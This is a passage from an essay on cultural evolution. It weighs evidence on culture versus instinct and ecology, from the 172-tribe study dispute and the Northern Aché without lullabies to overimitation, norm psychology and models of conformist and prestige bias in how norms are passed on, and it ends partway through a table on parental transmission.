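Towner, Grote and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *Problems modelling behavioural variation across Western North American Indian societies*, recreated as much of the analysis as they could and called for it to be completely redone. Their main objection is that the totals depend on how many predictors each set contains. If no predictor has any influence and the coefficients are random noise with a standard deviation of 1, their average absolute value is about 0.8. The absolute values then add up to about 8.8 for the 11 cultural history predictors and about 4.8 for the six ecological ones, so history appears nearly twice as strong when neither matters. The typical ratio in the real results was fairly close to this.

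The 70 per cent figure has the same weakness. If none of the predictors mattered and the best model for each trait kept one by chance, that predictor would be a cultural history one 11 times in 17, or 65 per cent of the time.

In their reply, *Cultural history, not ecological environment, is the main determinant of human behaviour*, Mathew and Perreault (2016) count ten predictors against seven and argue that AIC already deals with the problem by discarding noise. They also repeated the analysis with a correction that subtracts from each coefficient the average size it would have from noise alone, and report the same results. This helps but does not settle the matter, because AIC is lenient. In a large sample it keeps a useless predictor about one time in six, so if all 17 were useless, two or three would usually stay in. Chance would have made their coefficients large, and subtracting an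 average removes only part of that excess.

Several other objections concern the computing:

- *Extreme values.* For at least 29 traits the coefficients were implausibly large. For whether a tribe added salt to food, the totals ran to thousands of trillions. Mathew and Perreault removed these traits and found that the results did not change.
- *A distorted map.* Towner and colleagues argue that the method for condensing the distances between tribes was wrong for that kind of data. When they plotted its output, tribes that lived far apart from north to south could receive the same score. Mathew and Perreault answer that each row of their data describes a tribe and each column an attribute, such as its language group or its distance from a possible source of new practices, which is what the method requires. That is a reasonable defence of the language data, but it doesn't undo the warping in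 the plot.
- *One model per trait.* For most traits, many combinations of predictors scored almost as well as the winner. Towner and colleagues would average over them, because the best one may have won by luck.

The evidence for persistence over millennia is especially open to doubt. The measures that reach furthest back into the history of languages contained up to eight predictors, while the shallowest contained three. Towner and colleagues point out that the extra predictors alone could make deep ancestry look more important.

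Both sides accept that history and environment matter, and the best models for almost all the traits included both. The study makes it likely that ancestry affects behaviour in ways the environment does not explain. Its estimates of how much larger this effect is than the environment's, and how old it is, need independent analysis. Another study, *How much cultural variation around the globe is explained by ecology*, compares nine ecological variables with 66 cultural ones, including values, norms and personality traits. On average, ecology explained a substantial amount of the variation, even after allowing for similarities between neighbouring or culturally related societies.

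However, a link between ecology and behaviour is not evidence against culture. Netsilik parkas suit the climate, so they would appear in a regression as an effect of climate, but every Netsilik who could make one had learned how from somebody else. For this reason, Mathew and Perreault regard their estimate of the effect of social learning as conservative. Towner and colleagues argue instead that research should not set social learning against adaptation to the environment, since people adapt partly by learning socially. The two do overlap, but it still makes sense to ask whether people would have arrived at the same behaviour without learning from one another.

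### Evoked culture

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1992 that groups would sometimes behave differently even if their members learned nothing from one another. In their view, people everywhere share the same evolved psychology, but different conditions bring out different parts of it. They call the result *evoked culture*. It falls outside the definition of culture as socially learned information, but a visitor could mistake it for learned culture, because people in one group behave alike and differ from people in another.

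They illustrate the idea with imagined identical jukeboxes all over the world, each holding the same thousands of songs and choosing one according to its location and the date. All the jukeboxes in one city would play the same song, those in another city would play a different one, and the songs would change over time, even though no jukebox had copied another.

Food sharing is a standard example. Among the Aché foragers of Paraguay, hunters shared meat throughout the band, while families kept more of the plant food they gathered. A hunter may come home with nothing for days and then kill more than his family can eat, whereas gathering rewards effort more reliably. People may have an inborn tendency to share food when getting it depends on luck and to keep it when it comes from steady work. If so, the Aché need not have learned this pattern from their elders, and other foragers whose hunting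 is unpredictable should show it too.

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour suits local conditions, reason similarly. Jaeggi, Boose and colleagues (2016) discuss variation among humans, chimpanzees and bonobos in terms of *reaction norms*, evolved patterns by which individuals adjust their behaviour to circumstances. The term does not refer to shared rules.

Evoked and transmitted behaviour should differ in some situations.

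| Situation | If conditions evoke the behaviour | If people transmit it |
|---|---|---|
| A group moves to a new environment | It changes within a generation | It lasts for some generations, or changes as people copy their new neighbours |
| Unrelated groups live in the same environment | They behave alike | They differ, unless they have copied one another |
| Related groups live in different environments | They differ | They still resemble one another |
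| Everyone stops doing it, but the conditions remain | It soon comes back | It stays lost until someone reinvents it or learns it from outsiders |

*The acheulean handaxe* summarises a test of the first kind that the anthropologist Richard McElreath carried out in 2004. Farmers and herders on the Usangu Plains of Tanzania hold different attitudes. McElreath studied people who had switched between farming and herding to find out whether their attitudes reflected the people around them or their own experience. Social learning best explained belief in witchcraft. Whether people preferred friends or kin depended only on individual learning. Respect for elders depended mostly on individual learning, with a smaller effect of social learning.

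The result supports Tooby and Cosmides only in part. It shows that people can come to share an attitude without copying it, but they may have reached it by reflecting on their new lives rather than by instinct. Both sides should also expect a mixed outcome. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people transmit a good deal of culture, and climate cannot explain why a language has one word for water rather than another.

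The 172-tribe study bears on the same question, and in it Mathew and Perreault argue against evoked culture, among other explanations. If related tribes in different environments resemble one another, local conditions cannot be the only cause. But related tribes also share genes, so the resemblance would be weaker evidence of learned culture for a trait such as temperament than for a way of making baskets.

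### A people without lullabies

Lost behaviours offer another test. If a behaviour depends only on instinct and present conditions, people who lose it should recover it as long as those conditions remain. Dance and lullabies seemed likely examples, because many researchers regarded them as universal, and some explained human musicality as an adaptation for moving in time with others or soothing infants.

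The anthropologist Kim Hill spent 122 months with the Northern Aché between 1977 and 2020, and he saw no dancing and heard nobody sing to a baby. HealthDay's *Researchers Say Dance and Lullabies Are Learned, Not Hardwired* (2025) puts the group's population at about 800. Hill published the finding in 2025 with Manvir Singh, whose research had supported the view that both behaviours are universal. Neuroscience News' *Dance and Lullabies May Not Be Human Universals After All* reproduces their abstract.

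UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies Aren't Universal Human Behaviors* reports that Northern Aché men sing alone, mostly about hunting, and that women sing about dead relatives. Children sometimes imitate the adults' songs. Parents calm fussy babies with funny faces, smiles and playful talk. Singh observes that these parents would presumably find lullabies useful, since lullabies soothe infants elsewhere.

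The failure to observe parents singing to babies in these communities is fairly strong evidence that they do not do it. Parents who sing to babies do so often, so someone who lived there for a total of ten years would have had many chances to hear them.

Singh and Hill think that the Northern Aché once had both practices and lost them. Two explanations are possible, and they could both be partly right:

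- *An earlier fall in population.* The ancestors of the Northern Aché also lost shamanism, horticulture and the ability to make fire, apparently when their numbers dropped. Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is from a Land Without Lullabies* adds that genetic analysis suggests a link with earlier settled farmers, whose other descendants do have dances and lullabies. The Southern Aché still dance, according to Tarita (2025), in *This Indigenous Group Doesn't Sing to Babies or Dance*.
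- *Settlement on reservations.* Deforestation and epidemics drove the Northern Aché out of the forest in the twentieth century. Nautilus lists polygyny, club fighting, puberty ceremonies and hunting magic among the customs that disappeared after colonisation. Some elders can still describe them. If settlement had also ended dancing, one would expect the elders to remember that too.

Singh cautions in ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) that the finding "doesn't refute the possibility" of evolved adaptations for dancing and for responding to lullabies. An Aché baby might fall asleep to a lullaby as readily as any other baby, but this can't be observed unless someone sings one. The Northern Aché took up singing in church when missionaries introduced it, so they had evidently kept the ability to sing together while lacking the practice. Singh and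 Hill compare the practice to making fire, which people must invent and learn, unlike smiling.

A defender of evoked culture could still explain the missing dances by suggesting that people dance when they live in large groups with rivals to impress, and stop when their groups shrink. This explanation works less well for the missing lullabies, because babies still cried and needed soothing.

The Northern Aché's loss of fire-making also bears on survival. They kept embers alight and carried them from camp to camp, as Tarita recounts. They could live without a skill that seems indispensable only because they had learned to keep a fire going, and a band that let its embers go out would have had to get fire from its neighbours.

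### Instinct and culture in one person

The Northern Aché show, for lullabies and dance, that people may not develop a behaviour unless someone passes it on, even when they have the capacity and the need for it. This doesn't show that culture outweighs instinct overall, and it is doubtful that any study could.

When a parent sings to a crying baby, the crying is instinctive and the parent's urge to comfort the child probably is too, but the song is learned. The singing requires both the urge and the song, so we can't say which contributed more, just as we can't say whether a field's length or width contributes more to its area.

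Mathew and Perreault defend their comparison of history and environment by pointing out that biologists routinely separate the effects of genes and environment. But biologists do this by dividing up the variation between individuals. Nearly all the variation in how many legs people have comes from accidents and illness, even though people grow legs because of their genes. Similarly, culture might explain most differences between tribes without explaining most of what any member of a tribe does.

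Laboratory experiments have tested how often people copy others when they could instead work something out for themselves. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* cites several independent groups of researchers who found that people copy less than they should to get the highest payoff. Deffner and colleagues likewise describe social learning in earlier experiments as usually adaptive but underused.

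People in laboratory experiments often copy others less than one might expect. But laboratory tasks are short, and participants can learn a good deal by trial and error. Nobody can learn to make a caribou-skin parka that way in an hour. Participants have also already learned from others how to speak a language, use numbers and understand what an experiment is. People may prefer to trust their own judgement in small matters because they have already learned from their elders how to handle so many larger ones.

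How often people copy others also differs between societies, as the title of the China study indicates. If that difference is itself cultural, the tendency to copy is partly learned.

### What other animals learn from one another

If other animals depended on culture as people do, it would be hard to attribute humans' unusual success to culture. According to *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*, scholars once regarded culture as what separated humans from other species. Sixty years of research have since found culture across the vertebrates.

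Much of the evidence for culture comes from differences between groups. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, a review of research on animals, reports that chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans differ from place to place in 22 to 39 patterns of foraging, tool use and social behaviour. Researchers inferred that these differences were cultural by ruling out genetic and ecological explanations.

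That method has the same weakness as the comparison of tribes. *Animal cultures* points out that it misses feeding skills that animals learn from one another but also vary with the local ecology. It also misses anything that every group learns. The known list of animal traditions is therefore probably too short.

People who think humans are unique have usually fallen back on cumulative culture as the difference. Two experiments from 2024 tested whether animals can learn from one another something none of them could have invented alone.

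Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box that released food only after several steps in the right order. None of them solved it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to work the box. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a puzzle in which they had to complete an unrewarded first step to reach a sugar reward. No bee managed this alone, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. About a third of the untrained bees that watched a demonstrator then learned the whole sequence without that added reward.

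Both experiments show that animals can learn from others what they did not discover for themselves, which seriously challenges the view that only humans can. Neither experiment shows full cumulative culture, because a human experimenter supplied the invention, and no chimpanzee or bee improved on an earlier solution and passed the better one on. It is also hard to rule out that, with more animals and more time, one of them would have found the solution alone.

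Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates or because people copy it so faithfully. Animal traditions improve within a narrow range and then stop, whereas people keep finding new kinds of things to improve, as the makers of compasses did.

Humans also rely on their traditions for survival more than other apes do. Some chimpanzee communities crack nuts with stones, but the many that do not still feed themselves, whereas a Netsilik family without lamps, parkas or harpoons would not have survived the winter.

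## Whether the ability to learn culture is itself an instinct

A Netsilik child could learn to hunt seals at their breathing holes, but a chimpanzee raised in the same camp presumably could not, so the child must have been born with something the chimpanzee lacks. This leads to the objection that the contrast between culture and instinct is false, because culture depends on inborn abilities and a species that lives by culture is therefore still living by its instincts.

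The objection treats learning from others as a single ability, but it has at least three layers, which may have different origins. Consider a girl in Komodo who learns that breastfeeding women should not eat parrotfish:

- *Content.* What she learns is the taboo itself.
- *Rules for choosing whom and what to copy.* She may trust her mother over a passing trader, or do what most women in the village do.
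- *Basic attention and memory.* She has to notice what women eat, remember it, and connect it with what happens next.

Almost everyone agrees that the parrotfish taboo is not inborn and that babies are born with some ability to attend and remember. They disagree about whether the rules for choosing are inborn, and whether people are born with two more complicated abilities used in learning culture: imitating others and recognising that some behaviour is required or forbidden.

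### The case for inborn learning biases

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that natural selection shaped the rules people use to choose whom to copy. If these tendencies vary genetically, useful ones, such as copying the best hunters, the most respected people or the majority, should spread until everyone is born with them. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, count at least 26 such strategies that researchers have documented since the 1980s.

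In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich similarly proposed that people inherit two specialised mechanisms for dealing with norms. One detects that a norm is in force and works out what it requires. The other stores the norm and makes people want to follow it and to punish those who break it. The norms themselves can still differ from place to place.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects this theory but sets out the evidence that its supporters rely on:

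- Every known society has norms.
- Norms govern food, sex and status, which affect how many children people have.
- Children take to norms early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will pay to punish an unfair division between two other people.
- People follow norms when they have nothing to gain, as when they tip in a restaurant to which they will never return.

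### Copying steps that do nothing

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compares imitation in 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. An experimenter showed each of them how to use a metal stick to get a reward out of a box. She first removed a bolt on top of the box and pushed the stick into the hole beneath it, which achieved nothing because a barrier inside kept the stick away from the reward. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull the reward out.

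Each participant worked with two versions of the box. One was opaque, so participants could not tell that the steps at the top were useless. The other was clear, so they could see the stick hit the barrier. The table gives the median share of participants' stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Participants | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
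| Chimpanzees that began with the clear box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who began with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who began with the clear box | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless steps when they could not judge them, and mostly dropped them once they could see inside. The children copied them either way. In follow-up tests, the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not, and avoided raking against a transparent barrier, so they probably understood why the top hole was useless.

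The children did not copy just because someone was watching. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her, so in the main experiment she told them to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room. A hidden camera recorded them.

Psychologists call this behaviour *overimitation*, and people do not grow out of it. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had an accomplice, posing as a visitor, open it with some unnecessary steps. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied all of these steps, although they did not know they were in an experiment. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, researchers have found overimitation in several cultures but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. It is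 less clear how much overimitation varies between cultures, since some comparisons have found similar rates and others have found different ones.

Selection might favour such a habit because a person who copies everything does not need to know which actions matter. Burke and Wills could not tell which parts of the Yandruwandha's way of eating nardoo mattered. Overimitation is therefore consistent with an inborn readiness to copy. But by the age of three, children have spent years among adults who praise them for doing things properly, so they may have learned the habit. Horner and Whiten suggest that children may be more susceptible to cultural conventions than chimpanzees are. Children also copy selectively when they have a reason to. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, three-year-olds left out useless actions that the demonstrator had followed with "Oops".

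The contrast with apes is also smaller than it looks. The chimpanzees were watching a member of another species, and they did imitate when the box was opaque. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* concludes that in such conditions chimpanzees copy about as much as children do. Only humans seem to keep copying a step when they can see that it does nothing.

### Imitation and norms as learned skills

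Heyes argues that people learn to imitate and to handle norms in much the way they learn to read. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have built a mechanism for reading it, so children learn to read from other people, using abilities that evolved for other purposes. Heyes calls such a specialised mental process a *cognitive gadget*. Social interaction builds it in each child, and cultural selection improves it over generations.

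*The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a discussion of Heyes's work, explains her view that children can learn to imitate through ordinary association, even though imitation requires a child to turn the sight of someone else's movement into a movement of her own. A baby who waves her hand also sees it wave. After many repetitions, the sight and the movement become linked, so seeing another person wave prompts her to wave too. A sequence of such links would let her copy a longer action.

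Her account of norms starts from three kinds of behaviour: complying, enforcing and commenting. In *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, Monsó and Moore (2023) summarise her view that people act in ways that win approval, and react well to behaviour they like and badly to behaviour they dislike. General learning processes that humans share with other animals are enough for this. Children then learn to reason about what people ought to do by hearing adults comment on what is fair, rude or forbidden.

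Heyes allows that humans may differ from other apes through simple inherited changes of degree, such as a stronger interest in other people. But she denies that genes supply complex, uniquely human mechanisms dedicated to imitation or norms.

She argues, in part, that the evidence for inborn norm psychology fits her own view equally well. All societies might have norms because they all face similar problems of cooperation. Children's early grasp of norms would favor the inborn view only if they knew more than their experience could have taught them, and their experience is rich. For example, when Western parents look at picture books with their children, they talk about fairness when explaining why members of the child's own group deserve help.

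She also cites findings that a specialised mechanism would not lead one to expect:

- *People confuse what is common with what is right.* Told that members of a group usually listen to one kind of music, children aged 4 to 13 disapproved of a member who preferred another kind, saying things such as "that's not allowed".
- *Norms and other rewards share machinery in the brain.* When people hear that others agree with their judgement of a face or a tune, the same reward system responds as when they receive food or money.
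- *Punishing strangers at a cost to oneself is rare outside the laboratory.* In experimental games people do it readily, but the experimenter is always watching. In small-scale societies people seldom do so unless someone has seriously harmed them or their relatives.

Defenders of inborn norm psychology can answer that it was once safer to mistake a common behaviour for a required one than to miss a real norm. Heyes calls this a fudge unless they specify when that was true and show that people make the mistake in matching conditions today. Defenders can also attribute this mistake to an inborn conformist bias. Heyes replies that such a bias would affect all social learning, so it would not be part of a mechanism specialised for norms. The brain studies are weaker evidence than she suggests, because a specialised mechanism could also use the general reward system.

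Apes raised among people are a problem for Heyes. If social interaction builds the ability to imitate, these apes should acquire much of it. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* reports that they share some skills with children, including copying familiar actions on objects, but have trouble with new movements and with gestures that involve no object. Their upbringing evidently helps, which supports Heyes, but they still imitate less well than children. She can attribute the remaining difference to small inborn differences in attention or learning. But the more those inborn differences have to explain, the closer her position comes to the one she opposes.

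### Learning whom to copy

Schultner and colleagues propose that people could learn the rules for choosing by treating what others do as one more clue to what will bring a reward, and giving that clue more weight the better it has worked.

Suppose a hunter knows only that 80 per cent of his neighbours hunt rabbit. The value he expects from hunting rabbit is 0.8 × *w*, where *w* is the weight he gives to other people's choices. After each hunt he changes *w* by

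learning rate × (reward received − reward expected) × 0.8.

If *w* starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and a successful hunt is worth 1, one success raises *w* to 0.4. He now expects 0.32 from hunting rabbit. If the next hunt fails, *w* drops to about 0.27. Because the weight is attached to other people's choices rather than to rabbits, it also affects what he does when he faces an unfamiliar choice between two kinds of berry. After enough successes, he will look like someone with an inborn urge to follow the majority.

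Six online experiments with 1,941 people tested the idea. In one, participants chose 50 times between two colours, one of which paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. They also saw other people's supposed choices, which a computer had generated. The majority favoured the better colour for half the participants and the worse one for the rest. Everyone then chose between two new colours. On the first choice, 92 per cent of those whose majority had been right followed the majority, compared with 30 per cent of those whose majority had been wrong. Participants also applied what they had learned to a different task, in which they estimated how many items were on a screen and could revise their answers after seeing someone else's.

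In simulations, learners who started with no preferences came to copy the majority, people with high payoffs or older people, depending on their surroundings. They copied the majority less when conditions changed quickly, and more when a wrong choice could kill them. Evolutionary models predict the same patterns for inborn rules, so finding them in real people does not show that the rules are inborn. This is less certain for prestige, because the simulated learners could see how successful others had been but not whom others deferred to.

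Bumblebees show that copying can arise in this way. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which bees used other bees as a sign of food only after experience had linked the two. Bees that had met others alongside a bitter substance learned to avoid what those others chose.

The human experiments cannot show that people begin life without preferences. The participants were adults, and in the version of the model that generally fitted best, they started the experiments already giving some weight to what others did. They might have been born with that leaning or acquired it during their lives. Schultner and colleagues accept that people may have inborn biases, which experience then refines.

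Natural selection could produce both an initial tendency to copy others and the flexibility to change it with experience. In *Unpredictable benefits of social information*, van den Berg, Vu and Molleman (2024) simulated 1,000 individuals over 10,000 generations. Each inherited an initial tendency to copy and a degree of flexibility, which determined how much good or bad results changed that tendency. Inflexible individuals took over when copying was reliably useful or reliably useless. Flexibility evolved when copying worked well for some individuals and badly for others, and nobody could tell in advance which they would be. People may thus have inherited a capacity to learn whom to copy, along with some rough starting preferences.

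### Do all societies copy alike?

If genes fixed how readily people copy, copying rates should differ little between societies. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports an experiment in which 292 students designed arrowheads on a computer and could either adjust their own design or copy someone else's. When the best design stayed the same, the odds of copying were a little over twice as high for students in the Chinese city of Chao Zhou as for British students. Students in Hong Kong copied about as often as the British, and so did Chinese students who had moved to Britain within the previous two years.

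Genetic differences between Chinese and British people are therefore an unlikely explanation. The actual explanation is less clear, because the students who had moved came mostly from Shanghai, Beijing and Guangzhou, and people from big cities who choose to study abroad may have copied less before they left.

van Leeuwen, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *The development of human social learning across seven societies*, looked for common patterns as well as differences. They showed 605 children aged 4 to 14 a video of four other children using a machine with three pipes. Three of the four each dropped a ball into the same pipe, and the fourth dropped three balls into another. Every ball produced a toy. The child watching then received one ball to use. How often children copied anyone, and did not try the unused pipe, changed with age in different ways in different societies. It fell most clearly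 in Germany and Indonesia.

Among the 475 children who copied, the youngest and the oldest were the most likely to follow the majority, and van Leeuwen and colleagues found no sign that this pattern differed between societies. They had fewer than 70 such children per society on average, so they could have missed a moderate difference. The shared pattern suggests that children across societies develop a preference for the majority in a similar way, either because they inherit it or because majorities are worth following everywhere. How much children rely on others at all seems to depend more on where they grow up.

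### Ideas that suit the mind

Supporters of *cultural attraction theory*, among them Dan Sperber and Olivier Morin, think that focusing on whom people copy overstates the role of copying. In their view, learners rarely store an exact copy of what they see or hear. They rebuild it from fragments, using what they already know and find natural. Because human minds are alike in many ways, different people tend to change an idea in the same direction.

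Suppose a story has eight dull details and one frightening one, and each teller forgets half of the dull details but remembers the frightening one. After three retellings, only one dull detail remains with the frightening one. The frightening part has survived even though nobody copied the story accurately or picked out a prestigious storyteller, and it would probably survive in other villages too. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to remember and pass on information about threats, disgusting things and social relationships. They suggest that magic lasts for a similar reason. People readily believe that harming a doll will harm the person it resembles, so the practice can seem effective when it is not.

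On this view, inborn dispositions influence the content of culture as well as how people learn it. Unlike evoked culture, this content still requires transmission, because somebody has to tell the story. Heyes objects that these attractions are hard to test, since they mix learning, motivation and circumstances. The reasoning may also be circular if the only evidence that an idea suits the mind is that it has lasted. And the theory does little to explain arbitrary details, such as why the Komodo taboo covers rabbitfish as well as parrotfish.

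### How much of the contrast survives

Culture does depend on inborn abilities, but that does not make what people learn instinctive. The same newborn could grow up to observe the food rules of Komodo or those of Deder, depending only on the people around her. The distinction between culture and instinct therefore holds for most of what people learn, although inborn dispositions make some ideas easier to keep than others. It works badly for the rules about whom to copy, because people probably start with inherited leanings and revise them through experience.

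The unresolved part of the dispute affects how much a community could lose if its adults seldom enforced or discussed norms. If Sripada and Stich are right, children who grew up there would lack particular norms but could quickly learn new ones. If Heyes is right that parents, teachers and elders pass on the ability to grasp rules as well as the rules, these children would also be worse at learning norms of any kind.

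## How norms pass from one generation to the next

Children have to learn the particular norms of their community from other people, whether they inherit a readiness for norms or acquire it. Whom they learn from affects how fast those norms change. Some routes can change them within a few years, while others leave them much the same for centuries.

### Parents, other adults and friends

Suppose that 1 per cent of a population washes its hands before meals. If each child takes after a parent, and hand-washers raise no more children than anyone else, the share stays at 1 per cent. Even if they raise 10 per cent more children, the habit needs about 48 generations, or over a thousand years, to reach half the population. But if each hand-washer passes the habit on every year to one random person of their own generation, it reaches half the population within seven years.

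Norms learned from adults other than parents spread faster than those learned from parents, because one adult can teach many children. They spread more slowly than norms learned from other children, because new children have to grow up first. Norms that spread quickly are also easier to lose, since a rival norm can spread just as quickly. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review of research on foragers, accordingly links learning from parents to stable environments and learning from other children to rapidly changing ones.

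McElreath and Strimling (2008), in *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, used a version of Rogers's model to work out when children should copy a parent instead of another adult. If the right behaviour helps people raise more children, having a child is some evidence that a parent behaved that way, so parents are the better choice in a stable environment. After a sudden change, children whose parents behave wrongly learn nothing useful from them, but might learn what now works by copying another adult. Parents also lose their advantage if the right behaviour helps people survive childhood, because every adult has survived it. Parents are then the better choice only if children can copy them more accurately.

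### Who taught the Aka

In 1986 Barry Hewlett and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza published a study in which they asked the Aka, foragers in the Central African Republic, how they had learned 50 skills and pieces of knowledge. Researchers often cite it as showing that the Aka learned over 80 per cent of these from their parents. *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers* (Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, 2024) gives the figure as 84.5 per cent for parents and grandparents together.

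McElreath and Strimling doubt that the study can support such a precise estimate. It relies entirely on what people said about their own past, and the Aka behave so much alike that nobody could check the answers by comparing adults with their parents. The anthropologist Robert Aunger argued that people overstate their parents' influence because they feel they ought to have learned from them. In the Ituri Forest, he found that people got their first food taboos from their parents, but that later learning among adults strongly affected which taboos each person kept.

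A study of Stanford students found that they resembled their parents in many beliefs and habits, but parents and children also share genes, which could explain some of the resemblance.

When researchers watched 50 Aka children and adolescents instead of interviewing adults, parents accounted for only about 14 per cent of the learning they saw.

| Whom they learned from | Middle childhood | Adolescence |
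|---|---|---|
| Parents | 14% | 14% |
| Grandparents | 2% | 0% |
| Other adults | 27% | 58% |
| Siblings and others of their own generation | 56% | 28% |

Other foragers show the same gap. Among the Chabu of Ethiopia, 80 per cent of the adult men in one study said they had learned to hunt with spears from their fathers, but only 14 per cent of adolescent boys named their fathers when asked whom they preferred to hunt with. *Where innovations flourish*, an overview of how foragers learn, reports that children did about 75 per cent of the teaching that observers recorded among young Hadza and BaYaka, although adults were often within sight or hearing.

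Neither method gives the true share. Adults may credit their parents with skills they first met at home but mastered elsewhere. Observers usually follow a child for a few hours in the daytime, so they miss what parents teach at night and what they taught in the child's first years. Among Aka infants, parents did 71 per cent of the teaching. Hewlett and colleagues conclude that foragers learn mainly from parents until about the age of four, then from other children and, in their teens, increasingly from other adults. They add that learning from aunts, uncles and siblings may preserve culture much as learning from parents does, since relatives tend to know similar things.

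Most of this evidence concerns skills. Norms are harder to observe, and people may learn them differently. In *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026) observed 59 children in two Ethiopian communities. Teaching was more closely associated with knowledge that a child cannot pick up by watching, such as norms and kinship terms, than with practical skills. Nyangatom children, for example, learn gestures of respect from adults who instruct them and correct their mistakes immediately.

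The Nyangatom are herders who rank people by generation, and their children learned more from parents and other adults. Children of the more egalitarian Koygu, who identify as hunters, learned more from one another. These values may explain the difference, but Koygu women also have more children on average (7.3 versus 5.5) and live in a more crowded village, so a Koygu child has more playmates to learn from.

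### Following the majority

Learning from parents does not explain why neighbouring groups keep different norms. McElreath and Strimling point out that if people copied only their parents, a little migration would make the groups alike. The groups can stay different if people have a *conformist bias*, a tendency to adopt the most common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict.

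Suppose each young person looks at three adults, two of whom follow some rule. A learner who copies one of the three at random follows the rule with probability 2/3. A conformist follows it with probability (2 + *D*)/3, where *D* is the strength of the bias, between 0 and 1. With *D* = 0.3 this is about 0.77. If only one of the three adults follows the rule, the conformist's probability drops from 1/3 to (1 − *D*)/3, or about 0.23. Averaging over all the trios that a learner might meet gives the share of rule-followers in the next generation, *p*′, in terms of the present share *p*:

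*p*′ = *p* + *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The last factor is positive when more than half the population follows the rule and negative when less than half does, so the bias helps whichever side is ahead. If *p* = 0.6 and *D* = 0.3,

*p*′ = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.614.

The change in each generation is small, but it makes the next change larger. After ten generations, 83 per cent follow the rule. In a neighbouring village where 40 per cent followed it at the start, only 17 per cent still do.

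The difference between the villages can survive migration. Suppose they exchange 2 per cent of their people in every generation. Without the bias, villages that started at 60 and 40 per cent would be at about 51 and 49 per cent after fifty generations. With it, they settle at about 92 and 8 per cent, because most newcomers' children adopt the local rule. Even with the bias, the difference would disappear if the villages exchanged more than about 6.5 per cent of their people in each generation.

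The same bias also holds back improvements. Suppose 5 per cent of a village adopts a better rule for sharing water. With *D* = 0.3, its share falls to 3.7 per cent in the next generation. While a rule is very rare, the bias alone removes almost 30 per cent of its followers each generation. To offset that loss and spread, the rule needs some other advantage, such as visibly better harvests, that raises its share by more than about 43 per cent per generation. It has a better chance in a hamlet of ten adults, where six converts are a majority and conformity begins to work in its favour.

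Once a norm is common, conformity can preserve it even if it is harmful. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, cite littering, smoking and delinquency as behaviours that can persist because people follow those around them.

People who copy a random neighbour usually end up with the majority, so it is easy to overestimate how conformist people are. If 60 per cent of neighbours follow a rule, a learner shows conformist bias only if they adopt it more than 60 per cent of the time. Vallinder cites experiments that have found this bias. Hewlett and colleagues describe a mixture of conformity and innovation among the Aka. Many adults said they had learned particular songs and dances by watching and listening to many other people, but performers also improvise on the common pattern.

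### Copying admired people

People also choose whom to copy. The young hunter who measured the best hunters' arrows could see who brought home the most game. It is harder to tell who is the best healer or the wisest judge. In those cases, a learner can watch whom other people listen to and imitate, and so benefit from the effort they put into choosing. Researchers call the tendency to copy people others defer to *prestige bias*. Vallinder notes that deference can benefit both sides, since admired people gain influence and those who defer to them get closer access and more chances to learn.

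Prestige bias can spread harmful traits because learners seldom know which of an admired person's habits earned the admiration. A boy who wants to become a great hunter may copy a great hunter's drinking as well as his tracking. If the first few people admire someone for a poor reason, later ones may also take that admiration as evidence of merit and defer to that person too. Vallinder mentions people who choose products because a celebrity endorses them, even though fame in one field is little evidence of knowledge in another.

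A trait that people learn from teachers as well as parents can survive even if it harms the people who have it. Suppose a healers' remedy is mildly poisonous, and healers who take it raise two children each while other people raise three. If only their own children learned the remedy, it would become rarer. But if each healer trains five apprentices who take it too, the remedy spreads. European physicians bled their patients for centuries, and students kept learning the practice from respected teachers.

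### Parents against the neighbourhood

Parents may try to protect their children from outside influences. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier developed a model of how much effort parents put into this, and of what happens to minorities as a result. In the model, parents succeed in passing on their own trait directly with probability *d*. If they fail, the child copies someone at random from the whole population, in which a share *q* has the parents' trait. The child therefore keeps it with probability

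*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*.

The trait might be a religion. In the example below, minority parents pass it on directly six times in ten, while majority parents, who make less effort, do so one time in ten.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population (*q*) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Direct success (*d*) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
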